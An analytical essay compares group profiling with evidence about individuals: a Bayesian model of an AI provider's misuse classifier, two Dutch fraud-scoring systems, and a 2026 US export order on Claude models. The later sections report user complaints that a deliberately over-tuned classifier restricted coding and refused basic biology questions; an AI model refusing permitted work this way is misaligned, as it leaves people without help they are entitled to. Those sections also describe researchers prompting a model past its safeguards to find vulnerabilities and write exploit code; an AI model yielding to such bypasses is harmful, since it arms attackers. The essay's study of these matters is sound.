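In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI provider has 10 million users, and 100 of them are misusers trying to do serious harm, such as attacking a power grid. One million users belong to group G, which could be a nationality. Members of G are five times as likely to be misusers as everyone else, so about 36 misusers are in G and 64 are among the other 9 million users.

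If the provider bans G, it stops about 36 misusers and leaves the other 64 active. It also shuts out about 999,964 innocent people, or about 28,000 for each misuser it stops.

Suppose it instead uses a classifier that catches 90% of misusers and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. This flags 90 misusers and about 10,000 innocent users, or 111 innocent users for each misuser. That is far better than the ban, but a flag is still only a good reason to review an account, not to close it. Real detectors have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had a good overall score, but if one in a thousand cases were an attack, only 0.4% of the cases it flagged would be attacks.

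Bayes' rule shows how to combine the group's rate with evidence about a particular user. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of misuse after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is to come from a misuser than from an innocent user. For the classifier's flag, it is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900. The calculation then goes as follows:

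1. Before any evidence, the odds in G are 36 to 999,964, or about 1 to 28,000. Outside G they are 64 to 8,999,936, or about 1 to 140,000.
2. A flag multiplies both by 900, giving about 1 to 31 in G and 1 to 156 outside.
3. To turn odds into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two. One divided by 32 is about 3.1%, and one divided by 157 is about 0.64%.

Suppose a reviewer finds a further sign that is 100 times more common among misusers than among other users. For example, the user may have asked about one power station's control system over several weeks, with no apparent connection to the station. The reviewer may then find another sign of the same strength, such as an attempt to hide where the account's traffic comes from. If the signs are independent of each other and of the flag, each multiplies the odds of misuse by 100.

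| Evidence | Odds in G | Chance of misuse in G | Odds outside G | Chance of misuse outside G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 28,000 | 0.0036% | 1 to 140,000 | 0.0007% |
| Classifier flag | 1 to 31 | 3.1% | 1 to 156 | 0.64% |
| Flag and one sign | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 0.64 to 1 | 39% |
| Flag and two signs | 321 to 1 | 99.7% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

### When group membership changes the decision

Belonging to G makes the odds five times higher in every row, so it is always informative. A sensible provider would ban neither user after the flag alone, and both after two further signs. Group membership changes the outcome only after one further sign, when a provider that bans at 50% would ban the member of G but not the other user for the same conduct.

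It can avoid this by looking for the second sign before banning anyone. Suppose each sign appears in 90% of misusers and 0.9% of innocent users. Requiring the flag and both signs would then catch 73 of the 100 misusers, including 26 of those in G, and on average fewer than one innocent user. Banning G instead would stop ten more of the misusers in G but none of the 64 outside it.

Independent signs are hard to find. A security engineer who trips the classifier by studying malware may well hide her traffic for the same professional reason, so the second sign would be weaker evidence against her than it is in the table. The classifier may also have learned to associate G's language with misuse, in which case the provider would be counting group membership twice. If the classifier's false positive rate were 0.5% in G and 0.1% elsewhere, a flagged member of G would have a 0.64% chance of being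 a misuser, the same as anyone else who was flagged.

The best argument for using group membership is a shortage of reviewers. If a provider had time to review only 1,000 of the flagged accounts, it would find about 31 misusers by reviewing members of G and about 6 by reviewing other people. But the whole queue is about 10,000 accounts, and twenty reviewers who each handled fifty a day would finish it in about ten days. The provider would therefore have trouble claiming, as the army did in 1944, that there was no time to examine people individually.

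Even with a shortage, concentrating checks on the riskier group helps less than one might expect. Scientific American's *Face Value* describes work by William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, on the search for rare offenders such as terrorists. He found that checking people in proportion to their presumed risk catches no more terrorists than checking at random, because the same innocent people are checked repeatedly. The best rule is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so members of G would get about 2.2 times as many checks as others, rather than five times as many. A provider that keeps a record of the users it has cleared would waste less effort than Press's screeners, at least until those users' behaviour changes.

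All of this depends on misuse being rare, but lesser violations are much more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor AI models, assumes that about 8% of real queries are malicious. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude bans") reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms. If 5% of users were misusers, about 98% of the flags from the example's classifier would be correct, and a provider would gain very little by asking about nationality. Knowing group membership helps most with rare and grave misuse, where a group rule is also most tempting.

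### A single catastrophe

Supporters of a group rule can reply that counting misusers is a mistake, because one engineered pandemic, or one attack that blacks out a country for a month, would outweigh any amount of inconvenience to people who lose a chatbot. The army's case in 1942 had the same form, since a single saboteur might have wrecked a shipyard.

Severe enough harm can justify a very imprecise rule. Suppose losing access costs an innocent user $240 a year, the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Banning G then costs about $240 million a year, or $6.7 million for each of the 36 misusers it stops. Most misusers would do far less damage than that, because most attacks fail. But if one in a thousand would cause a catastrophe within the year, the ban would on average prevent more damage than it costs as long as the catastrophe cost more than $6.7 billion, and a pandemic would cost far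 more.

That calculation compares the group ban with doing nothing. If the provider already bans everyone the classifier flags, it has stopped 32 of the 36 misusers in G, and banning the rest of the group stops fewer than four more. The catastrophe would then have to cost about $67 billion for the group ban to break even.

The 9 million people outside G include 64 misusers, and the classifier misses about six of them. If a catastrophe would cost more than about $336 billion, then by the same arithmetic banning everyone outside G is worthwhile too. In that case, the provider should withdraw the dangerous capability altogether or keep it for users it has vetted. Banning G alone is therefore the best of these choices only when the catastrophe would cost between $67 billion and $336 billion. The upper limit is five times the lower one because members of G are five times as likely to be misusers.

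The subscription price probably understates what people lose. Many customers value the service at more than they pay, and the price does not include what Stevens called the "insult" to the law-abiding 98%. If the true loss is ten times higher, both limits are ten times higher. The people the army removed in 1942 lost homes, businesses and years of freedom, so defending their exclusion with this calculation would require a far larger threatened harm per saboteur.

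### How reliable a fivefold rate would be

The calculation so far assumes a fixed fivefold rate, but real adversaries react to the rules they face. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell access to users in China. Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) cites reports that Ant Group and ByteDance got access through overseas entities and cloud services. Most people who buy resold access probably just want to use Claude, but a paid hacker has more reason to make the effort.

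In the example, suppose the provider adds extra checks for G and half of G's misusers respond by posing as outsiders. G would then contain 18 misusers in 1 million users, and everyone else 82 in 9 million, so G's misuse rate would be only about twice as high. If 72% of G's misusers posed as outsiders, members of G would be no riskier than anyone else.

But evasion does not always defeat profiling. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, modelled a terrorist who can take a harmless trial flight to learn whether the airport's profiling system has marked him for a thorough search. In their example, the basic check catches him 20% of the time and the thorough search 85%, and the system marks him 60% of the time. Without a trial flight, he attacks and has a 41% chance of getting through. With one, his overall chance falls to 32%, because he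 gives up if he finds that the system has marked him. An AI provider would benefit less from this deterrent effect, since a hacker who finds one account under suspicion can open another.

Martonosi and Barnett also compared ways of improving security. With the same numbers, making the basic check one percentage point more effective lowers the terrorist's chance of success by one point, while making the profiling one point more accurate lowers it by only 0.65 points. They did not compare the costs of these improvements. Improving the search of every passenger can be expensive, but improving a classifier that already runs on everyone may be cheaper.

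A provider would most likely get the fivefold figure from its own records of past bans, which have the weakness Brennan suspected in Oklahoma's arrest data. If reviewers examined one in ten accounts in G and one in fifty elsewhere, the records would show a fivefold difference even if the true rates were equal. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* deals with the same problem in police data, where officers' choices about whom to search determine which offences get recorded. Those choices can be only loosely related to actual risk. According to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time, and could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks by concentrating on people likely to carry one.

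The provider could avoid the bias by reviewing accounts at random, but serious misusers are so rare that finding even ten would take about 280,000 reviews in G and 1.4 million outside it. A provider would probably never know the ratio with any confidence.

Even an accurate ratio may apply to the wrong kind of misuse. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) discusses two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis who faced drug charges in the 1990s after a package of drugs arrived at their address. Hmong people made up 6% of the city's population but were involved in 95% of its known smuggling cases, so ancestry seems to multiply the odds of guilt by about 15. If the package alone made guilt 50% likely, adding ancestry would raise the probability above 90%.

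Di Bello and his co-authors reject that step because a rate for all smuggling need not hold for the particular crime in question. In their invented example, 74% of all burglars have earlier convictions, but only 40% of those who burgle wealthy areas by day do. Similarly, G's high rate might come mostly from spam and be no evidence about attacks on power grids. The example shows that group evidence can mislead, but their conclusion that it has no value for a specific crime seems too strong. If 1% of the population has a conviction, as they assume, a conviction would still make someone 40 times likelier to be the daytime burglar.

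If the true ratio in the AI example is two instead of five, banning G stops about 18 misusers instead of 36. After a flag and one sign, the chance of misuse is 62% in G and 45% outside it, instead of 76% and 39%. Banning G alone would then be the best choice only for catastrophes costing between about $132 billion and $264 billion.

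## Two Dutch fraud-detection systems that relied on nationality and its proxies

The Dutch government has run two systems that scored people for likely misuse of public money and had staff check the highest scorers. The first, at the tax authority, raised the scores of parents claiming childcare benefit if they lacked Dutch citizenship. The second, at the student finance agency DUO, used no data on nationality or origin, but gave high scores more often to students with a non-European family background. The government has since accepted that both systems discriminated.

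### How the childcare-benefit model worked

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays an advance before checking much, so it may discover a mistake and reclaim the money only long afterwards. From 2011 it focused increasingly on fraud, partly for political reasons. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

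In 2013 the authority began using a self-learning "risk classification model". The Dutch data protection regulator investigated it in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report from July 2020. The model worked roughly like this:

1. The authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. Training produced a scorecard, with points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and childcare.
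3. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores by hand.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan citizenship counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish Germans from Ghanaians. The head of the benefits office stressed that lacking Dutch citizenship could never produce a high score on its own. Justice Kavanaugh later put the same restriction on the use of ethnicity in immigration stops. The restriction has the same weakness in both cases, because the factor still decides the outcome when the others fall just short of the cut-off. The regulator published part of one scorecard, on which citizenship is worth either 8 points or −1, but those numbers are hard to interpret without the points for the other indicators.

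A high score could delay payment while the authority asked the parent for documents. The employee who handled the case could not see which indicators had raised the score. The regulator still considered the employee's role enough human involvement to take the model outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

### Why the citizenship indicator was unlawful

Citizenship is relevant to childcare benefit because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, and the conditions for lawful residence depend on their nationality. The finance minister also said that the tax authority had added the indicator because of what earlier checks had found, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that fined him. Such findings can mislead, as arrest records can, if inspectors had already been checking foreigners more closely. The minister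 conceded that the indicator had lacked a proper, objective justification.

The regulator objected mainly that citizenship was a poor proxy for the right to the benefit. A Polish mother registered with her municipality and a Ghanaian father with a valid residence permit were eligible, but the model raised their scores just as it did for people who were not. The authority could have tested whether each applicant was Dutch, a registered EU citizen or the holder of a valid permit. Because that test would have been more accurate and less intrusive, the regulator found the citizenship indicator unnecessary and discriminatory. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about alimony in *Orr*.

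The authority removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed it no longer improved the predictions. Officials said parents were making fewer mistakes, thanks to better public information and a better application form. That may be right, but an indicator also stops improving predictions once the other indicators carry the same information, so its removal does not show that foreign parents stopped getting higher scores.

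Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called the model racial profiling, because treating foreigners as more likely to cheat reflects an assumed link between ethnicity and crime. The regulator had found discrimination by nationality, but could not establish that the authority intended to distinguish by ethnic origin or should have foreseen that it would. This narrower finding fits the design of the indicator better, since a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent got the same points for citizenship as any other Dutch citizen. Determining whether the model as a whole disadvantaged ethnic minorities would take figures on the origin of the parents it flagged.

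### From 150 suspect tax returns to 6,047 applicants

The authority also used nationality in fraud investigations, in a way much closer to *Korematsu*. Tax officials had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, all filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. An employee told the regulator that officials suspected someone of exploiting Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were committing fraud. In January 2014 the benefits office nevertheless pulled the records of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. The regulator could not work out why. In its own analysis, the office found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and suggested that location was a more likely explanation.

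A month later, two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again, and the office pulled the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied in the previous seven months. It rated 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters.

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, held that singling out one nationality requires "very weighty reasons", a standard from European human rights law. It found that the tax authority had not shown these searches to be necessary, and it found no evidence that recording nationality had ever helped a fraud investigation.

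As in *Korematsu*, the government misinformed the body reviewing it. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete.

In November 2021 the regulator fined the minister €2.75 million for the indicator, for using nationality in fraud investigations, and for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file. The minister accepted the findings.

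### What happened to the families

Using group membership only to decide whom to check can still harm honest people, because they can fail the check, as many parents did. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could lead to an accusation of fraud and a demand to repay a large sum at once. The authority long treated entitlement as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000. Families lost their homes, and some broke up. The authority also had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them, which rewarded accusations whether or not they were true.

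The model cannot have caused most of the false accusations. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, but at 100 applications a month, the model would have selected roughly 7,000 applications between 2013 and October 2018. Other parents came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childcare agency, which is also a form of judging people by a group. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to the model.

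The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021, and the government promised victims a fixed sum but then had trouble deciding who the victims were. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites seven sources who told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the errors, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

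The government has now finished nearly all its assessments of parents' claims (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). Compensation for further losses is slower. The foundation that handles many of those claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the end-of-2027 target (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). The total cost may also rise, because in November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

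### DUO's score for students

Dutch students could get a special grant if they lived away from their parents, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO scored more than 350,000 students to decide whose address to check. Unlike the tax authority's model, this one learned nothing from data. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the whole formula:

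risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for its higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points ranged from 120, for a student of 18 or under with the same postcode as her parents, down to 5, for a student of 25 or over who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some older students, depending on their ages in official records and how long they had lived away. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

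For example, two 19-year-olds might each live 8 kilometres from their parents, which is worth 65 points. The student in the lowest level of vocational education scores 78, which is high, and the student at university scores 52, which is average. If the vocational student moved to a room 30 kilometres from her parents, her score would fall to 30.

Distance from the parents' home is a sensible criterion, since a student can easily register at a nearby relative's address and keep living at home. DUO also considered vocational students more likely to cheat, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). But students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, as the education ministry acknowledged in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*, and students with a non-European background are also more likely to be in vocational education.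 A student who really rented a room near her family got the same points as one who was lying.

Correcting the formula would not have ended the unequal treatment, because DUO's staff also contributed to it. The consultancy PwC, which investigated for the ministry, found that staff carried out more checks in areas with many immigrants. Even among students with low scores, those of non-European descent got more home visits, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

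Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023. Students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases about reclaimed grants, and students won one case in four, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The figures were alarming but weak statistical evidence, because people who go to court are not a random sample of those who get checked, and investigators at that stage had to guess students' backgrounds, partly from their surnames.

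### Measuring the effect on a group

The share of a group that such a score flags depends on two things:

share of group flagged = sum, over all combinations of inputs, of (share of the group with that combination × 1 if the score flags it, 0 if not)

The part after the multiplication sign is the same for everyone, so any difference between groups comes from the part before it. That part is not in the formula for the score, so an auditor with the complete formula and every student's score still could not tell how often DUO flagged students with a non-European background. Deleting a nationality field has the same limitation, because combinations that are common in the group stay common.

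Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had the missing data. For each combination of education, age and distance, it counted how many grant recipients were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and left out very small groups, so the auditors never learned any student's origin.

Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an audit could manage without such data. They used a program that repeatedly splits students into clusters, looking for differences in how often DUO rated them high risk. Only afterwards did they use the official counts to estimate who was in each cluster. These are the results for the 214,599 students in 2014 whose distance from their parents was known:

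| Typical students in the cluster | Share of students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, living near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| Higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| University, living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |

The 2019 figures show a similar pattern. These figures are rates for clusters, not for people of different origins. If origin made no difference within a cluster, the 2014 figures would mean DUO rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. The real gap was probably wider, because within a cluster the students living nearest their parents tended to score highest and were also more likely to have a non-European background.

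By itself, the clustering showed only that vocational students who live near their parents get high scores, which was already clear from the formula. Only the counts from Statistics Netherlands connected these scores to origin. Clustering would be more useful for a complicated model, where it could at least suggest which groups to investigate.

Privacy law makes it hard to get the data needed to check a system for discrimination. The GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, and the regulator fined the tax authority partly for keeping records of second nationalities, which could have helped an auditor. The regulator was right that benefits staff had no use for these records. The DUO audit offers a way to check for discrimination while protecting privacy, since a separate body can hold the sensitive data and release only totals. An AI provider would find it harder to check this way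 whether its classifier penalised some nationality, because no statistics office keeps a register of its users.

### DUO's missing evidence

DUO could have defended its score against a claim of indirect discrimination by showing that the criteria were an appropriate and necessary way to prevent grant fraud, which is a legitimate aim. But PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had never evaluated how well the algorithm worked. After eleven years, DUO could not show that distance was a good predictor of cheating, although it may well have been. The auditors' data recorded the outcome of a manual review for only 3,179 students.

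In March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised for the indirect discrimination, and later that year the government announced a €61 million compensation plan. Dijkgraaf had already stopped the use of risk profiles, and DUO was to check students at random instead. A state commission has since advised the government to abandon data-driven profiling and check either at random or everyone, as Cursor's *State Commission* reports.

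Random checks work better for student grants than for the rarest kinds of AI misuse, which they would almost never find. If cheating is reasonably common, random checks will catch some of it and also produce the unbiased figures that DUO never had. But checking everyone takes far less work for an AI provider than for DUO, which had to send inspectors to students' homes.

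## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department responded to a reported flaw by requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two new Claude models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Within three weeks it had tightened its screening of users' conduct by training a classifier to block the kind of request that had caused the alarm, and the department then dropped the requirement.

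### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations it had invited to use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter went further and required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever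 located", which on its face also covered Americans working abroad.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. His second letter also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again from 1 July.

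### How export law normally treats foreigners

Lutnick's order extended the rules on deemed exports, which had already caused trouble for General Motors as an employer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. Under its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), a company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign person only if it would need one to send the same technology to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

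The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom, who counts as British even while visiting the United States. The rules exempt US permanent residents, so if Lutnick meant "foreign person" in its usual sense, a Chinese citizen with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable in Chicago. Anthropic's announcement mentioned no such exception.

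The department once considered using country of birth instead of citizenship or permanent residency. Officials were concerned that tens of thousands of people born in China had become Canadian citizens and faced few restrictions in American laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions withdrawn*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) kept the existing test because citizenship and permanent residency reflect an affiliation that a person has declared, whereas birthplace is a matter of geography. A birthplace test would have been much closer to the ancestry rule in *Korematsu*, since nobody can change where they were born. Applicants for a licence must still state birthplace.

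Each application covers one person. The employer submits the person's passport, visa and CV, explains any gaps in the CV, lists research and military service, and describes the work in detail. The bureau's policy is to approve the application if the employer accepts the licence conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. Nationality therefore triggers a closer check, and the result depends partly on the individual.

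Lutnick's order removed the distinction between countries, so a Canadian needed a licence just as a Russian did. Individual review remained formally possible because Anthropic could apply for licences, but one application per person was unworkable for a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Phone numbers and internet addresses suggest where a user is, not the user's nationality. Anthropic had identity documents from only some users, and a passport would not have shown whether its holder also had a green card.

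Business customers were even harder to screen. A company may have built Claude into its sales software or into an agent that runs by itself, and a foreign employee or contractor could be behind any request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to work out which of their users and tools could reach the models, directly or indirectly, but few could have done this on a Friday evening.

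The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to shut the models down for everyone. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it gave access to a barred foreign national, but would lose only revenue and goodwill if it shut out an American.

Anthropic knew what its users had asked Claude to do, at least in the conversations it retained, but it did not know most users' citizenship. The order therefore required information that was harder to get than evidence about conduct. People usually defend group rules as quicker than examining individuals, which assumes that the provider already knows who belongs to the group.

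### The reported flaw and Anthropic's reply

The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. In his letter, Lutnick expressed fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

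An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Barring users by nationality suits this problem poorly, because a method of bypassing a safeguard works for anyone who knows it. An American criminal could have used it as easily as a Russian officer. The official's account suggests that the administration wanted the models withdrawn from everyone and used export law because that was the tool it had. If so, Anthropic's shutdown achieved what the administration wanted. This is an inference, and Lutnick may have been thinking only of foreign spies.

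Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, the Amazon technique gave Chinese intelligence only what it could already get from a Chinese model.

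Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion. Its flagship product was offline, and it was preparing to list its shares after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself. It said researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is better evidence, but it also comes from Anthropic's account.

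The government had a better argument than the particular vulnerabilities in the report, which was that Fable's screen might have more serious holes. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model behind a screen, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a way to unlock a wide range of its hacking abilities. A small hole found within days of release is some evidence of larger ones, and an official who waited for a serious one might act too late. This is a good argument for restricting Fable until Anthropic had improved the screen, but it gives no reason to treat a hospital in Toronto as more dangerous than one in Buffalo.

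### The classifier that replaced the order

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier triggers, the system notifies the user and has Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answer the request instead.

The new classifier also produced more false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that attackers who get slightly past the block still don't reach anything dangerous. It had already made that margin unusually wide for Fable, and it acknowledged that the new classifier would flag still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable now restricted coding tasks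 and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at telling legitimate requests from misuse, but its announcement included no false positive rate, so outsiders could not judge how many legitimate requests the classifier was flagging.

Each mistake by the classifier does much less harm than a mistake under the order did. A programmer in Nairobi wrongly flagged by the classifier gets a weaker answer to one request, and a programmer in Boston who types the same thing should get the same treatment. Under the order, the Kenyan lost access to the model entirely, whatever she wanted it for. However, the classifier's mistakes fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack, and a security engineer whom it flags ten times a day may feel that Anthropic has barred her profession.

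The 99% figure is also weak evidence about the next technique somebody invents. A ban on foreigners would in theory stop a foreign intelligence officer however cleverly he phrased his requests, but in practice an intelligence service that wanted Fable badly would use an American's account, and a nationality rule doesn't block accounts that appear to belong to Americans.

It is hard to compare the two methods from this episode, because Anthropic built the new classifier while the order was in force, and the government could reasonably argue that the order produced the improvement. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models, faster warnings about serious flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. But none of this work involved finding out which users were foreign. The department lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed what Fable would do, and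 foreigners regained access without any new check on their nationality.

### How far the order resembled Korematsu

The order most resembles Korematsu in its secrecy. Lutnick named the foreign services he feared but did not set out his evidence, and the government published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked him for the technical evaluations in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. In 1944 Justice Jackson had complained that the Court had only DeWitt's unsworn account.

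Anthropic was much better placed to challenge the government's evidence than Fred Korematsu had been. By the evening of the order, it had reviewed a report that it believed the order was based on, and within weeks it had published a rebuttal with test results. Korematsu's lawyers did not have access to the intelligence that contradicted General DeWitt. Ordinary foreign customers could not examine the evidence either, but they had a wealthy company arguing on their side.

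The government's claim of urgency in 2026 was more believable than the army's was by the time it finished the removals. An official explained the delay and estimated its length, and the controls ended after 18 days. DeWitt had believed that no amount of time would be enough to tell the loyal from the disloyal. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release, so the emergency seems to have rested on a single new report.

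Like the 1942 exclusion, the order covered a whole class. It barred every foreign person, including Anthropic employees who had presumably helped build the models. The regulation Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreigner in the world unprecedented. The order was very imprecise, since it covered most of humanity to stop a few intelligence services. Its breadth also made it less insulting than a ban on one feared nationality would have been, because a Norwegian who lost access had little reason to think that Lutnick considered Norwegians disloyal.

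The order restricted access based on citizenship and residence, not ancestry. Korematsu would have kept his access, and his Japanese parents probably would have too, if the law counted them as permanent residents. An American born in Tehran would have been treated like any other American.

The losses were also far less serious. Foreigners lost access to two models for 19 days and could still use Anthropic's others, while the people the army removed lost their homes and their freedom. A start-up that had built its product on Fable may have suffered real damage, but the general shutdown also affected its American competitors.

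Export law also differs in purpose. Justice Black's argument depended on some members of the excluded group being disloyal. Export controls are meant to decide who receives a technology, so they do not depend on that premise. The government may refuse a licence to an entirely honest Brazilian engineer because it does not want the design to be in Brazil.

This defence works well for a machine tool. Once the tool is in a factory abroad, the seller cannot see what the buyer does with it, so the government has to decide beforehand who may have it. The defence works much less well for Fable, because users received only answers, while the model stayed on computers where Anthropic could read requests, block them and close accounts. Anthropic also required customers to let it retain Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The order was a response to a fear of misuse, which brings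 it closer to predicting what people will do, something export law is supposed to avoid.

### The argument over the order

Export lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, the bureau had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the bureau authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that authority. Lutnick also invoked a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

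Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the order exceeded the export control statute. This was a stronger argument than one based on equality, because *Trump v. Hawaii* leaves the federal government wide freedom to distinguish between citizens and foreigners. The department lifted the controls a week after the suit, which left little for a court to block.

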